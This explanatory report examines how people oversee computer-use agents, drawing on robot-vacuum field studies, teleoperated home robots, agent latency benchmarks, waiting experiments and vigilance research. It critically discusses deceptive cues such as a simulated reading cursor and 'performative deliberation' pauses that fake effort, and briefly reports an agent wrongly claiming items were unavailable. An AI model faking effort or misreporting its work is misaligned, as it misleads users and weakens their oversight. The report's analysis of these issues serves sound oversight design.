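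The agent's software can't show any of these cues until the model has chosen the next action, and it could then perform that action at once, so a visible preview usually requires a deliberate pause. A one-second pause before each action would add more than four minutes to a 250-step task. It makes more sense to pause only before actions that would be hard to undo, and only when someone is watching.

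### Previewing the result

Knowing which button the agent will press doesn't help much if the user doesn't know what the button does. A preview of the result could help, but even a plausible one isn't always enough. *Foresee* (2026) studied generated previews for people following instructions, and some participants saw what a step would produce without understanding why it mattered. For instance, two drawings can look identical even though their parts move separately in only one of them, and the difference doesn't show until someone tries to move a part. The study recommends showing a later moment, when the difference becomes visible.

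Two museum ticket orders could have the same date, number of tickets and price, although only one is refundable. A useful preview would show what happens if the buyer cancels. *Foresee* also recommends making earlier previews easy to find again, because one participant understood a preview only after carrying out the step.

An agent's actions are harder to preview because a website's response to a click may be unknown until the click happens. A generated image of the confirmation page could look convincing but be wrong. For a purchase, it would be safer to repeat the total and refund terms already on the page.

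The table shows how much of the robot research these software studies have tested.

| Finding with robots | Counterpart on a screen | What the software studies tested |
|---|---|---|
| Curved paths reveal the goal early | Pointer path that gives away its target | Yin and colleagues tested a visible cursor, but not the shape of its path |
| Forethought makes viewers surer | Highlight or label before a click | Son and colleagues collected comments on a floating character and messages, but had no version without them |
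| Attempts reveal the goal and the obstacle | Message naming the blocked action | Untested, though users ask for it |
| Reactions make a robot seem smarter | Visible response to success or failure | Untested |

### Looking more capable than it is

The last row of the table is the basis of a serious objection to expressive machines. Takayama and colleagues also varied what their robot did after each task. In some clips it rolled away briskly after a success and slumped off slowly after a failure, and in others it didn't react. Viewers rated its intelligence and competence at 4.72 out of 7 when it reacted and 3.86 when it didn't. Succeeding at the task raised the same rating from 3.86 to 4.74, so reacting improved the robot's apparent ability about as much as succeeding did.

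Kwon and colleagues similarly found that people who compared the two stuck robots thought the expressive one was more trustworthy and a better teammate, though both had failed at the same task.

The higher ratings may be partly deserved. A robot that reacts to failure appears to have detected it, and an agent that detects it has picked the wrong date is more useful than one that doesn't. But PR2 hadn't detected its failure, because the animator had added the slump. An agent could also apologize without having detected an error, and a pause can look like careful thought when the software is only waiting for a page to load. Neither robot study measured whether people later relied too much on the robot, so overreliance is a plausible but unproven harm.

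The cursor in the text editor is a clearer case of a misleading cue. The language model received the text all at once, but between suggestions the cursor wandered through the essay as if it were reading, following partly random rules that Yin and colleagues had based on watching eight colleagues edit. People still used the cursor to judge where the AI was reading and how long to wait for it, although one suspected that the version without a cursor was reading the whole text too. The cursor was informative when it moved to a passage the model had chosen to change, and misleading otherwise. Legible motion can be misused in the same way, since Dragan showed that the mathematics can be extended to deception.

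Telling users that the movement is simulated may not be enough. In *Perspectives on agency*, Takayama (2011) distinguishes how people perceive a machine in the moment from what they believe about it on reflection. Her example is a developer who helped write the software that let the PR2 robot deliver drinks. The robot could still feel like a waiter to him when it handed him a beer. The argument rests on examples and doesn't test warnings, but it suggests that the cues themselves need to be accurate.

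The most reliable way to show the next action is to generate each cue from the command that the software is about to carry out. When the model outputs a click at some point, ordinary software can look up the button there, outline it and display its text. If the model has described its next action as choosing Saturday but the click would land on Sunday, the label will show "Sunday", and the buyer has a chance to stop the click.

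## What people learned from living with household robots

A preview of an agent's next click only helps someone who is watching. Studies of robot vacuum cleaners show how long people keep watching a machine that works slowly at home, and how they deal with its mistakes afterwards. The main studies used the Roomba, iRobot's disc-shaped vacuum, which drives itself around the floor and returns to a charging base. The early models couldn't map a house, so they crossed each room on partly random paths and often got stuck.

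### The households

Forlizzi and DiSalvo published an influential early field study in 2006. According to *Domestic Robot Ecology* (Sung, Grinter and Christensen, 2010), the study found that owners cleaned more often, both by plan and on impulse, and moved obstacles to help the robot. Forlizzi later found that families were still using the Roomba after a year, but had replaced the ordinary Hoover she compared it with. This early American work covered 14 households, according to *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot* (Fink, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013).

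In *My Roomba Is Rambo* (2007), Sung, Guo and colleagues interviewed 30 enthusiasts from an online Roomba forum, who had owned a robot for ten months on average. Their answers show how far people will go for a robot they like, but not how common such devotion is.

In two later studies, researchers gave Roombas to people who hadn't bought one. Sung, Christensen and Grinter (2009), in *Robots in the Wild*, followed 30 households in the Atlanta area for six months each, and the 2010 paper reports more results from the same homes. Fink and colleagues ran a similar study with nine Swiss households in 2011. Both teams relied mainly on interviews, home visits and what people reported, because they thought cameras and usage logs would be too intrusive.

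### From watching to leaving the house

Most people tested the robot on its first run. The Atlanta households followed it for about 15 minutes and then looked in the dust bin to see how much it had picked up. Parents put their own feet in its way to find out whether it could hurt a child. Others tried it near stairs, and some of the Swiss participants put it on a table to see whether it would drive off the edge. They were trying to provoke the failures that worried them most while they were close enough to grab the robot. The museum buyer could do something similar by having her agent make a cheap, refundable booking first.

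Over the next month or so, the Atlanta households explored what the robot could do and ran it more often than their floors needed. Most had settled into a routine by about two months, and after that Sung and colleagues saw little change in how often households used the robot or who used it. On a checklist of activities, most households ticked "watch it for fun" at two weeks, but hardly any did at six months.

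That item measures entertainment, so the fall may only mean that the novelty wore off. Some households ran the robot while they were out, which is better evidence that they had stopped supervising it. One Atlanta household kept it under a table by the front door as a reminder to switch it on when they went out. In Switzerland, two of the three households that fully adopted the robot started it every morning as they left home.

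A third of the 141 Swiss runs with a usable record of their length lasted 15 minutes or less, which Fink and colleagues attributed to people stopping the robot by hand before it had finished. Some participants didn't trust it enough to leave the room or the house while it was on. Most also found the noise annoying, which made staying to supervise unpleasant. One woman liked the sound because she could tell from it that the robot was working.

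### Rearranging the home

Owners could leave the robots alone because they had changed their homes, not because the robots had become any better at cleaning over these months. Of the 30 forum enthusiasts, 27 had made such changes, often after following the robot to see where it got caught. They lifted wires off the floor and raised chairs so the robot could pass underneath. One threw out a shaggy rug, and another bought a refrigerator with enough space below it for the robot.

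People only had to make some changes once. An Atlanta household put a book under a lamp so that the robot would stop climbing the base, and another cut the tassels off a rug. People had to repeat other jobs, such as folding up rugs and collecting toys, before every run.

One man in the Swiss study, who lived alone and worked in IT, took a week to make his flat what he considered "Roomba-safe". During the first days he often came home to find the robot stuck, and each time he worked out the cause and fixed it. Even after that week, he had to lift the coffee table onto the sofa and move the chairs before each run, and he did so for all six months.

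His method worked because the hazards stayed in the same place and were easy to identify. When a robot gets stranded on the base of a lamp, its owner can see exactly what to fix. But the fixes applied only to his flat. One Roomba owner on a forum took the robot to his parents' house and became protective of it because so many things there could jam it.

Learning from failures could also be expensive. Robots in Atlanta broke a full-length mirror, sucked up toys and damaged furniture. Owners were fairly forgiving in the first weeks, according to Sung and colleagues, because they thought the robot was still learning its surroundings, though the owners were doing most of the learning.

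The buyer can prepare her computer for an agent in a similar way. She can give it a card with a low limit, a browser profile with no saved passwords, and copies of her files instead of the originals. But she can't rearrange the museum's website, so the pre-ticked donation box will still be there next time, and the museum may move it without telling her.

### Sounds, maps and no-go zones

The Roomba used beeps and lights to signal the start and end of cleaning, success, failure and the need for repairs. These signals let people do something else while it worked, if they were within earshot and knew what the beeps meant. At the last Atlanta visit, the researchers asked when the robot made sounds. Most users could describe the start, stop and low-battery signals, but some participants didn't know it made any. The man in the Swiss flat was at work when his robot got stuck, so he could not have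 heard a beep.

The robot's lack of a map also created work for its owners. Before delivery, every Atlanta household marked its entire home as the area for the robot to clean. By six months, people typically ran it in one room at a time and chose a different room for the next run. In 2010, Sung and colleagues recommended that robots map the whole house, let owners choose which part to clean, and notify them when the robot needs maintenance.

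Owners also set up no-go zones. They blocked the robot's path with toy cars and other objects. Some models came with infrared "walls" to mark a boundary, but a few Swiss participants found these hard to use. A woman with Persian carpets let the robot clean only her kitchen. The Swiss households did 35% of their ordinary vacuuming in bathrooms but only 2% of their robot runs, because they feared wet spots would damage the robot. One woman was glad a door sill kept the robot in her kitchen, while one family thought their sills made it less useful.

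Many newer vacuums build a map, let the owner draw no-go zones in an app, and send a phone alert when they get stuck. Such an alert would have reached the man at work, but he would still have had to go home to free the robot. Maps and zones save owners from carrying the robot between rooms or building barricades, but owners still have to pick up toys. Schneiders, Kanstrup and Skov studied robot vacuums and lawnmowers with 24 participants in *Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation*. The physical environment and breakdowns were still among the study's main themes.

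Leaving the robot alone also led people to forget about it. Some Atlanta households hid it behind a couch and then didn't think to use or maintain it. Reports of technical problems rose in the later months, even though routines were stable. Dust on the sensors, for example, could make a Roomba drive in circles. Some owners left its cleaning brush beside their house keys as a reminder. An agent that runs in the background could need similar upkeep when a login expires or its standing instructions go out of date.

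### Why some households stopped

After six months, three of the nine Swiss households had made the robot part of their routine, four used it occasionally, and two had stopped using it. All nine had been interested in trying one. The occasional users wanted to keep theirs but said they wouldn't have bought it.

High expectations may have been part of the problem. Before seeing the robot, people in the households that later gave up rated their overall impression of it at 5.7 out of 7, while those in households that adopted it gave it 4.5. These averages come from only 15 people, so they are weak evidence. But interviews also suggested that most people expected the robot to clean better and faster than their ordinary vacuum. Fink and colleagues thought the hardest thing for people to learn was to let the robot work without interfering.

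Roomba owners on the forum said that cleaning with the robot took longer than vacuuming by hand, but they preferred it anyway. This suggests that people judge a machine's speed partly by what they are doing while it runs. An hour of slow cleaning matters little if the owner is out, but it takes up an hour of her time if she has to stay and watch.

Having to prepare the home for the robot put some people off. An Atlanta man had said beforehand that he would rather not have a robot if he had to clear the floor for it, and he stopped using it after a few runs for that reason. One of the Swiss families that gave up had tried running the robot downstairs at night, but the noise woke the parents.

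Reliability mattered even to people who liked the results. An Atlanta woman renamed her robot Ricky the day after it arrived and sent the researchers news articles about robots. When it broke down, she accused the researchers of handing out machines "preprogrammed to fail". Her household was satisfied with how well it cleaned but gave up on it after five months because it failed so often.

An agent could lose users in the same way. If the museum buyer has to write careful rules, answer questions and restart the agent twice, she may decide it is quicker to buy the tickets herself, even if the agent always gets the right ones.

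### Home robots with human operators

A general-purpose home robot has to do many chores and handle many kinds of objects. The company 1X sells a humanoid called NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month, according to Oitzman, an editor at a robotics news site. Notebookcheck's *1X NEO* reports that the company planned to deliver it to the first private customers in the United States by the end of 2026. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes hands that sense touch and control their force, but argues that NEO still needs reliable autonomy to handle everyday chores.

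When NEO can't do a task by itself, a 1X employee can control it remotely at a scheduled time. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* adds that 1X had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous. In October 2026, a Russian technology magazine reported that an operator in a virtual-reality headset still controlled the robot on sale (Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026)).

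The controls for NEO's owner resemble those of a software agent. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* explains that she schedules tasks in an app and can end them at any time. Human operators take over only on request, and NEO's ears light up blue when they do. Anyone in the room can see the light, but an owner who schedules the laundry for when she is out would need the app to show afterwards whether an operator took over. Otherwise, she may credit the robot with the operator's skill and trust it with a task it can't do alone.

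The Particle.news summary *1X Opens Preorders for NEO Home Robot as Teleoperation Raises Privacy Questions* lists further safeguards. Operators see people as blurred figures and must respect no-go zones that the owner sets in the app. A no-go zone for a robot vacuum mainly prevents accidents, but here it also protects the owner's privacy from a stranger. It would protect her better if the software stopped the robot at the boundary than if operators were only told to stay out.

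Accounts conflict on whether NEO owners must share their data. Particle.news reports that early buyers had to accept data collection in their homes to train the system. But according to 1X's FAQ, as quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO.

Evidence on how people judge the robot's speed comes from press demonstrations, which Particle.news describes as slow, error-prone and often dependent on operators. These are first impressions from people who didn't live with the robot. They are also hard to interpret, since a movement may be slow because of the operator's caution or the remote connection rather than the robot's own ability.

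Robot makers often don't disclose in their promotional videos whether a robot is acting autonomously or under remote control. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked videos from robot makers and sorted ten of them by label. Three, all from Figure, were labeled autonomous. One had partial labels, five had none, and the site could not check the 1X video because it had no captions. Without a label, viewers can't judge what the robot can do by itself, though a missing label doesn't prove that someone was steering it. An opinion piece in The Robot Report argues that 1X should be open about when its robots are under remote control, partly because this would increase trust.

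### How far the comparison with software goes

The vacuum studies are the best evidence here about long-term use, but a vacuum differs from a computer-use agent in ways that affect how safely someone can leave it alone.

| | Robot vacuum | General-purpose home robot | Computer-use agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visible progress** | Noise, movement and a cleaner floor | Movement and finished chores | A display that the user may not have open |
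| **Possible damage** | Mostly objects at floor level | Anything it can reach, drop or knock over | Money, files, messages and accounts |
| **Reversibility** | Easy to clean again, but breakages are permanent | Similar, with more breakable objects | Ranges from an edited draft to a sent payment |
| **Variety** | One task in the same rooms | Many tasks in the same rooms | Many tasks on websites that change |
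| **Signs of failure** | Often stops in plain sight | A dropped glass is obvious, a badly washed one less so | May end with a normal confirmation |

The early Roomba's partly random path was not legible motion, and an owner watching it had little idea which spot it would clean next or how much was left. Owners could tolerate this because a run carried little risk and they could inspect the floor later. A computer-use agent's display can show much more, such as a plan and a list of finished steps, and it needs to, because the user can't hear the agent working in the next room as they could a vacuum.

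Owners learn less from experience when the tasks vary. After a few weeks with a robot vacuum, an owner knows which rug will trap it. But someone who uses an agent to buy museum tickets on Monday learns little about what could go wrong when it files an expense claim on Tuesday. The pattern from the vacuum studies should therefore transfer best to a task that an agent repeats on the same website, such as a weekly grocery order. The user could watch the first few orders, set a spending limit, block substitutions she dislikes and then stop watching. She would have to start watching again if the shop redesigned its checkout.

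Even with a familiar task, an agent's failures may be harder to notice than a robot vacuum's. A vacuum's failures can also go unnoticed. One Swiss complaint was that the robot sometimes missed dirt because it couldn't see where the dirt was, and a full dust bin shows only that it collected something. But the owner walks across the floor every day, and the next run may pick up what the last one missed. If an agent books museum tickets for the wrong Saturday, the confirmation email looks like any other, and the buyer may not find out until she arrives.

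A lack of alerts is therefore less reassuring with software. If a vacuum is back on its charger and hasn't sent an alert, it has probably covered at least some of the floor, and its owner can check how much. If an agent reports no problems, it may have succeeded or it may have missed a mistake. Before the museum buyer stops watching, she needs a way to find out about errors the agent can't detect, such as a separate program that compares the date on the ticket with the one she asked for.

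## How people experience waiting for an agent

Owners put up with slow robot vacuums because they could go out while the robot cleaned. Someone using an agent to buy museum tickets may not have that option if she wants them before her lunch break ends. How long she waits depends on what the agent spends its time on, and the wait can change her opinion of the result, sometimes for the better.

### Where the time goes

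Early agents could take longer to do a task than a person would. Lee (2025), in *Computer-use agents seem like a dead end*, asked OpenAI's Operator to put 16 groceries in an online basket. It left out three on the first attempt. On the second, it lost its login and wrongly reported that some items weren't available for delivery. Filling the basket took more than 30 minutes and several interventions, while Lee ordered the same items by hand in under four minutes.

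Newer agents order groceries more accurately. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT and Claude can now order groceries for you*, got correct orders from both products in June through their built-in connection to the delivery service Instacart. Grumiaux (2026), in *ChatGPT peut faire les courses à votre place*, had ChatGPT fill a supermarket basket without errors in November, but asked whether the time saved was worth the preparation, the permissions and the usage quota.

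Benchmarks are a better guide to speed, because they run the same tasks under the same conditions. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, timed dozens of agent configurations on identical virtual machines. GPT-6 Astra, set to low reasoning effort, averaged 89.5 seconds per task on 50 OSWorld tasks. It needed only 5.9 steps, because it often combined several clicks and keystrokes in one. Performing the actions and returning a screenshot took about 2.2 seconds per step, and the other 13.1 seconds were mostly model time:

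5.9 steps × (13.1 + 2.2) seconds = about 90 seconds

At the same pace, a 30-step museum booking would take 30 × 15.3 = 459 seconds, or about seven and a half minutes.

Model calls also took up most of the running time when Abhyankar and colleagues measured Agent S2, an open-source agent, in 2025. Planning took 53% of the time, and checking whether the last action had worked took another 34%. Screenshots and actions took less than 2% each. The model received the history of the whole run at every step, so late steps could take about three times as long as early ones.

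Much of the remaining time is spent waiting for pages to load. With OSWorld's standard software, a click takes about 2.5 seconds from command to new screenshot, including a fixed two-second pause. The right length for this pause is a guess, and *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found pauses from 0 to 10 seconds in the official OSWorld scripts. The agent gets a screenshot of a half-loaded page if the pause is too short, and sits idle if it is too long.

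The screen can also change while the model is thinking. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) demonstrates this with a moving balloon. The agent picks the right spot to click, but the balloon has moved by the time the click arrives. In a ticket shop, the last afternoon slot could sell out during the same delay.

Su and colleagues added a small model that monitors the screen and resumes the agent when the page is ready. This cut the time spent outside the main model's calls by a third, but the average task time fell only from 666 seconds to 615 because those calls took up most of it. Aggarwal and colleagues found that removing the pause altogether was counterproductive. GPT-6 Astra received some screenshots before the program had responded, took more steps, and averaged 99 seconds per task.

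Extra steps and retries can add far more waiting time than page loading does. One agent that Abhyankar and colleagues studied wasted 72 of its 100 steps in loops while trying to make Bing the default search engine, and the longest loop lasted 27 minutes. Another agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which a beginner could do in under 30 seconds. More reasoning per step can therefore save time overall. When Aggarwal and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 3 Flash Preview from low to medium, its average time fell from 492 seconds to 268 because it repeated fewer failed actions.

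Whether an agent is slower than a person now depends partly on the task.

| Task | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 16 groceries, June 2025 | Under 4 minutes | Over 30 minutes (Operator) |
| OSWorld | 112 seconds (median) | 90 seconds (GPT-6 Astra, low effort) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | About 1.6 hours (median) | 15 minutes (GPT-6 Astra, high effort) |

The human figure for OSWorld comes from *OS-Omni* (2026). The agent figures for the two benchmarks are averages over selected tasks and include failed attempts, so an agent that gives up early looks better than it should. The 15-minute figure is also well below the roughly 40 minutes in OpenAI's own simulations, which used a different setup.

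*ComponentBench* (2026) tested agents on single interface elements and found that even the fastest configuration, which ran the small model GPT-5.4 mini, took 3.7 times as long as a person. If the buyer only needs to untick a donation box, she should probably do it herself.

### The limits of 0.1, 1 and 10 seconds

Interface designers have long worked with three rough limits on how quickly a computer should respond. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, summarise them:

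| Delay | What it concerns | Example with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.1 seconds | The response feels instantaneous, as if the user were moving things directly | Moving the mouse after a takeover |
| About 1 second | The user's train of thought continues | Confirming that a correction has arrived |
| About 10 seconds | The user's attention begins to drift | Finishing one step |

These thresholds are approximate and vary with people's expectations. For example, people used to fast web searches notice a delay of just over a second. A pause of around four seconds can disrupt a conversation.

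At 15 seconds per step, an agent exceeds the longest limit, 10 seconds, before its first click and again at every later step. The buyer's attention may already have wandered when the date changes on the screen. Faster models would help, but each step would have to take about a third less time just to reach that limit.

The shorter limits still apply to the controls. A pause button should visibly respond within a tenth of a second, even if the software needs longer to cancel a model call. Otherwise the buyer can't tell whether her click registered, and she may press the button again and accidentally resume the run.

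### Leaving and coming back

The classic limits are based on a person who stays at the screen. If a task takes minutes, the person is likely to read their email or leave the room. Their experience then depends more on when they check back than on the agent's speed.

Suppose the seven-and-a-half-minute booking reaches an approval prompt after six minutes, but the buyer doesn't look until minute 20. The agent has been idle for 14 minutes, during which the basket may have expired or the slot may have gone. If the booking can still go ahead, she gets her tickets after 21 and a half minutes. A model that worked twice as fast would save her only 45 seconds if she still came back at minute 20, whereas a notification at minute six could save almost 14 minutes.

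When the buyer returns to the task, she also has to remember what she asked for and work out what has happened since. If the question is whether 11:45 is acceptable, she needs to be reminded that she requested the afternoon and told that the afternoon is full. If the prompt said only "Continue?", she would have to reconstruct this from the trace. Reviewing a finished run takes more than a reminder, but even a short question needs enough context to make sense to someone who has been thinking about something else.

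A wait of several minutes can therefore be easier than one of 20 seconds if the buyer can use the time and knows that the agent will notify her. An unpredictable run is harder to plan around, so she may keep checking whether the agent needs her input and end up supervising it.

### A chatbot that seemed more thoughtful when it was slower

People don't always think less of a machine for being slow. Tan and colleagues asked 240 American adults who regularly used AI assistants to complete three writing tasks with a chatbot. About half did creation tasks, such as inventing a slogan or filling a gap in an article. The rest did advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend considering a career change.

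Each person was also randomly assigned a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first words of every reply appeared. The rest of the reply followed at a fixed rate. GPT-4o wrote the answers in all conditions. While people waited, they saw only a pulsing cursor, with no message about what the chatbot was doing. At the end, they rated its answers on seven qualities, each from 1 to 7.

People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers 5.76 for thoughtfulness on average, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also rated the answers less useful than people who waited 9 seconds did, at 6.19 compared with 6.44, but the 20-second group's usefulness ratings didn't differ reliably from either group's. Delay had no significant effect on the other five ratings, which included trust, or on how demanding or frustrating people found the work.

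People sent the chatbot about as many prompts with a 20-second delay as with a 2-second delay. The type of task mattered more. People averaged 6.2 prompts on creation tasks and 5.1 on advice tasks, and they rated the answers to creation tasks as clearer, more relevant and more useful.

Of the 140 people who had noticed a delay, 63 said it made little or no difference to them, and 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Some worried about a fault, especially after long waits. One person in the 20-second group wondered if the internet connection had failed.

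The effects on ratings are small, about a third of a point or less. The experiment tested seven ratings, so one might look significant by chance, and the usefulness result (p = 0.028) is more likely to be a fluke than the thoughtfulness result (p = 0.007). Tan and colleagues also excluded 63 people whose actual delays exceeded the intended ones by more than 20%. Still, the experiment is decent evidence that a pause of several seconds can make the same model's work seem more thoughtful.

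### Virtual characters that seemed worse when they were slower

*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in spoken conversation. Fifty-four people in virtual-reality headsets talked to nine characters, including a shop clerk, a hotel receptionist and a museum host. The characters started to answer after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds.

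During the delay, some characters stood still. Others had a loading icon above their heads and made a processing sound. The rest touched their chin or the back of their head and said something like "Hmm, let's see...". Every participant experienced all nine combinations of delay and behaviour.

When the characters stood still, people found them less engaging and less competent with a 6.5-second delay than with a 1.5-second delay. People also felt more uncomfortable and were less willing to talk to the characters again. The thinking gestures made the two longer delays feel shorter, but didn't significantly improve the other ratings. The loading icon and sound had no significant effect on any of those ratings.

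The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict.

| | Tan and colleagues | Maslych and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversation** | Typed | Spoken, with human-looking characters |
| **Request** | Write or improve a text | Return a shirt, check in, ask about an exhibit |
| **Delays** | 2, 9 or 20 seconds | 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds |
| **Delays each person met** | One | All three |
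| **Effect of longer delays** | Answers seemed more thoughtful | Characters seemed less competent |

The most likely explanation is that people expected different waits. In speech, people usually answer each other in under a second, and a silence of more than four seconds suggests that something has gone wrong. People don't expect a receptionist to think for long about a routine check-in, but a chatbot writing part of an article has a plausible reason to take its time. People in the virtual-reality study could also compare slow characters with fast ones, while Tan and colleagues' participants had no faster version for comparison. Neither study varied these factors separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

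People are probably patient while a computer-use agent compares tickets, but lose patience when it takes 15 seconds to press "Next". Neither experiment tested this, and neither included waits lasting minutes.

### Visible effort

People may value a service more when they can see the work it involves. Ryan Buell and Michael Norton named this effect in *The Labor Illusion* (2011). They built simulated travel websites that made people wait for flight results. Some sites listed each airline as they searched it, while others showed only a progress bar. People sometimes preferred a slower site that displayed its work to one that gave identical results instantly. Buell and Norton attribute this partly to reciprocity, because people felt that the service had made an effort for them. On a simulated dating site, however, showing the effort made people less satisfied when the match was poor.

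A live view shows a computer-use agent's work as it happens. Someone buying a museum ticket can watch the agent open the calendar, scroll through the ticket types and compare times. Some of this is useful evidence, such as which dates the agent checked. But in Buell and Norton's experiments, showing the work raised people's opinion of results that were no better. Watching the agent scroll at length through the museum's website could likewise reassure the buyer about a ticket for the wrong day.

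### Progress displays when the remaining time is unknown

The usual advice is to show a progress indicator during any wait, partly because people tend to overestimate how long they have waited. Maslych and colleagues review the mixed research on how these indicators should move. In some studies, bars that started fast and slowed down kept more people from giving up. In others, people preferred bars that moved steadily. Interactive animations could make a wait feel shorter by distracting people from it.

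Much of this research measures how the wait feels or whether people keep waiting. People overseeing an agent also need to know when to come back and whether to step in. A progress bar that starts fast to encourage them would mislead them about both.

An accurate progress percentage depends on how much work is left, which an agent's software can rarely determine. The time a person would need is a weak guide. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, only 11% of the tasks that a skilled person could finish within half an hour were easy for agents, and 44% were hard. The number of steps doesn't reliably indicate time either. In *OS-Omni*'s tests with people, macOS tasks took more steps than Android tasks (89 compared with 46) but less time (165 seconds compared with 207).

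| Display | When it is truthful | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage or countdown | The amount of work is fixed and known | The agent may discover new work or repeat old work |
| Spinner | It stops when the agent stops | It may keep turning after the agent has frozen |
| Elapsed time and time since the last action | Always | An agent in a loop still looks busy |
| Finished plan items | Something other than the agent's own report confirms them | The last item may take longer than all the others |
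| Range from earlier runs | The runs were on the same site and of the same kind | The site may have changed |

When the length of a wait is unknown, elapsed time and the time of the last action are probably the best additions to the current plan step. For repeated tasks, the display could add a range, such as "Earlier bookings here took 4 to 11 minutes." It could also show the next step that involves the user, such as "You'll need to approve the payment." That would be more useful to the buyer than a percentage, because she would know to keep her phone nearby.

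Loops need a separate warning. Abhyankar and colleagues detected them by comparing successive steps, counting a step as part of a loop if at least two of these four stayed nearly the same: the plan, the wording of the action, the click position and the screenshot. They used this test to analyse failed runs afterwards, but ordinary software could apply it during a run and display "No change on the page after six attempts". None of the studies here tested whether these displays help people return at the right time, so the recommendation is based on what the software can detect.

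### Slowness is weak evidence of quality

People who take a delay as a sign of thought may trust a slow agent more than its work warrants. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged slower algorithmic advice to be more accurate. Their own participants didn't report more trust after longer delays, so the experiment doesn't show overtrust. But people may check an answer less carefully if they think it is more thoughtful, and the experiment didn't measure checking.

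For computer-use agents, time and quality are only loosely related. On OSWorld, Aggarwal and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% in 127 seconds at low reasoning effort and 87.6% in 348 seconds at high effort. On the harder OSWorld 2.0 tasks, however, going from low to medium effort raised the score from 35.3% to 59.9%. Users therefore can't tell from the waiting time whether the agent is doing useful work. An agent that takes eight minutes may have compared every available slot, or it may have spent six of those minutes clicking a button that didn't work.

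The remedy is to show what the agent did during the wait. The buyer can verify a message like "Checked all Saturday and Sunday afternoon slots", but not "Thinking carefully...", which may not even be true. A company could also display that kind of message during a delay in which the agent does nothing. Tan and colleagues discuss this as performative deliberation, a deceptive design in which pacing or hesitation simulates mental effort. Users can't easily tell how much of a delay was spent on real work.

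### Deliberate pauses

Tan and colleagues nevertheless suggest that developers of some productivity tools might slow down replies on purpose. They draw on positive friction, the idea that a small obstacle can interrupt automatic behaviour and make people think. They cite studies in which well-framed delays helped people distinguish good AI advice from bad and reduced overreliance. They also warn that developers should disclose a pause intended to influence users or let users control it.

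The study's data give little support for adding an empty pause. Only five people described using the wait productively, for instance to reread the instructions or plan the next prompt, and all five were in the 9-second groups. The higher ratings after longer waits don't show that people made better decisions, and a delay that raises people's opinion of an answer without improving the answer is bad for oversight.

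A pause is much easier to justify when it gives the person something to check and time to act. Before paying, the agent could show "Two tickets, Saturday 14:00, $54, no refunds. Paying in 10 seconds", with a button to stop. The buyer can then see the reason for the delay while they can still prevent a mistake.

If the user has gone to make lunch, the countdown will run out and the agent will pay, so the payment should wait for her answer.

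## What long monitoring does to attention and trust

An agent that waits for the user's answer before making a payment protects her if she has left the room. A user who watches the whole run may still miss a mistake, because people get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. A reliable agent makes it easier to miss mistakes, since each successful run gives the user less reason to look closely at the next one.

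### Mackworth's clock

Research on vigilance began during the Second World War, when British radar operators flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for the blips that revealed German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a research review mainly about tank crews, reports that these trained and motivated operators missed more blips as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

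Mackworth tested people with a clock whose hand normally moved one second at a time. About 12 times every half-hour it jumped two seconds, and the watcher had to press a button. Sessions usually lasted two hours, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. Later experiments with many other tasks found that the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of it came in the first 15.

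Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, while urging people to pay attention had no effect, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), by psychologists at Dalhousie University. In a 1958 experiment the paper describes, 30-second pauses every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

An experiment for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, came closer to the work of watching an agent. Fifty-two people monitored a simulated air traffic display for two hours. The screen always showed sixteen aircraft, and ten times every half-hour the text beside one of them changed. People took longer to notice the changes as the session went on.

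### Five harmful actions in 1,000

Suppose an agent performs 1,000 actions and five of them are harmful, such as paying a bill twice. The overseer's decision counts as a hit if she stops a harmful action, a miss if she lets one through, and a false alarm if she stops a harmless one.

At about 15 seconds per step, the run would last a little over four hours, with a harmful action every 50 minutes on average. Mackworth's watchers had a signal every two and a half minutes, and people miss more signals when they are rarer.

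The hit and false-alarm rates in this table are illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

| Overseer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions stopped | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 80% | 2% | 4 | 1 | 20 | 979 |
| Later, more reluctant to stop the agent | 60% | 0.4% | 3 | 2 | 4 | 994 |
| Later, worse at spotting harm | 60% | 2% | 3 | 2 | 20 | 978 |
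| Not watching | 0% | 0% | 0 | 5 | 0 | 995 |

The person who isn't watching has the highest accuracy, because letting every action through is right 99.5% of the time. The fresh overseer is less accurate, but she prevents four of the five harmful actions. Whether this is worth 20 needless interruptions and four hours of her day depends on how serious the harm would be. It probably isn't worth it if the harmful actions are double payments of $10.

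Her own experience is a poor guide to that choice. If the harmful actions are spread randomly through the run, any given 100 actions have a 59% chance of containing none. She could watch 100 actions closely, see nothing wrong, and conclude that she had wasted 25 minutes. If she then ignored the next 100, most likely nothing would go wrong then either. Even when something does go wrong, she may not find out for weeks, so inattention can feel justified long after it has started to cost her money.

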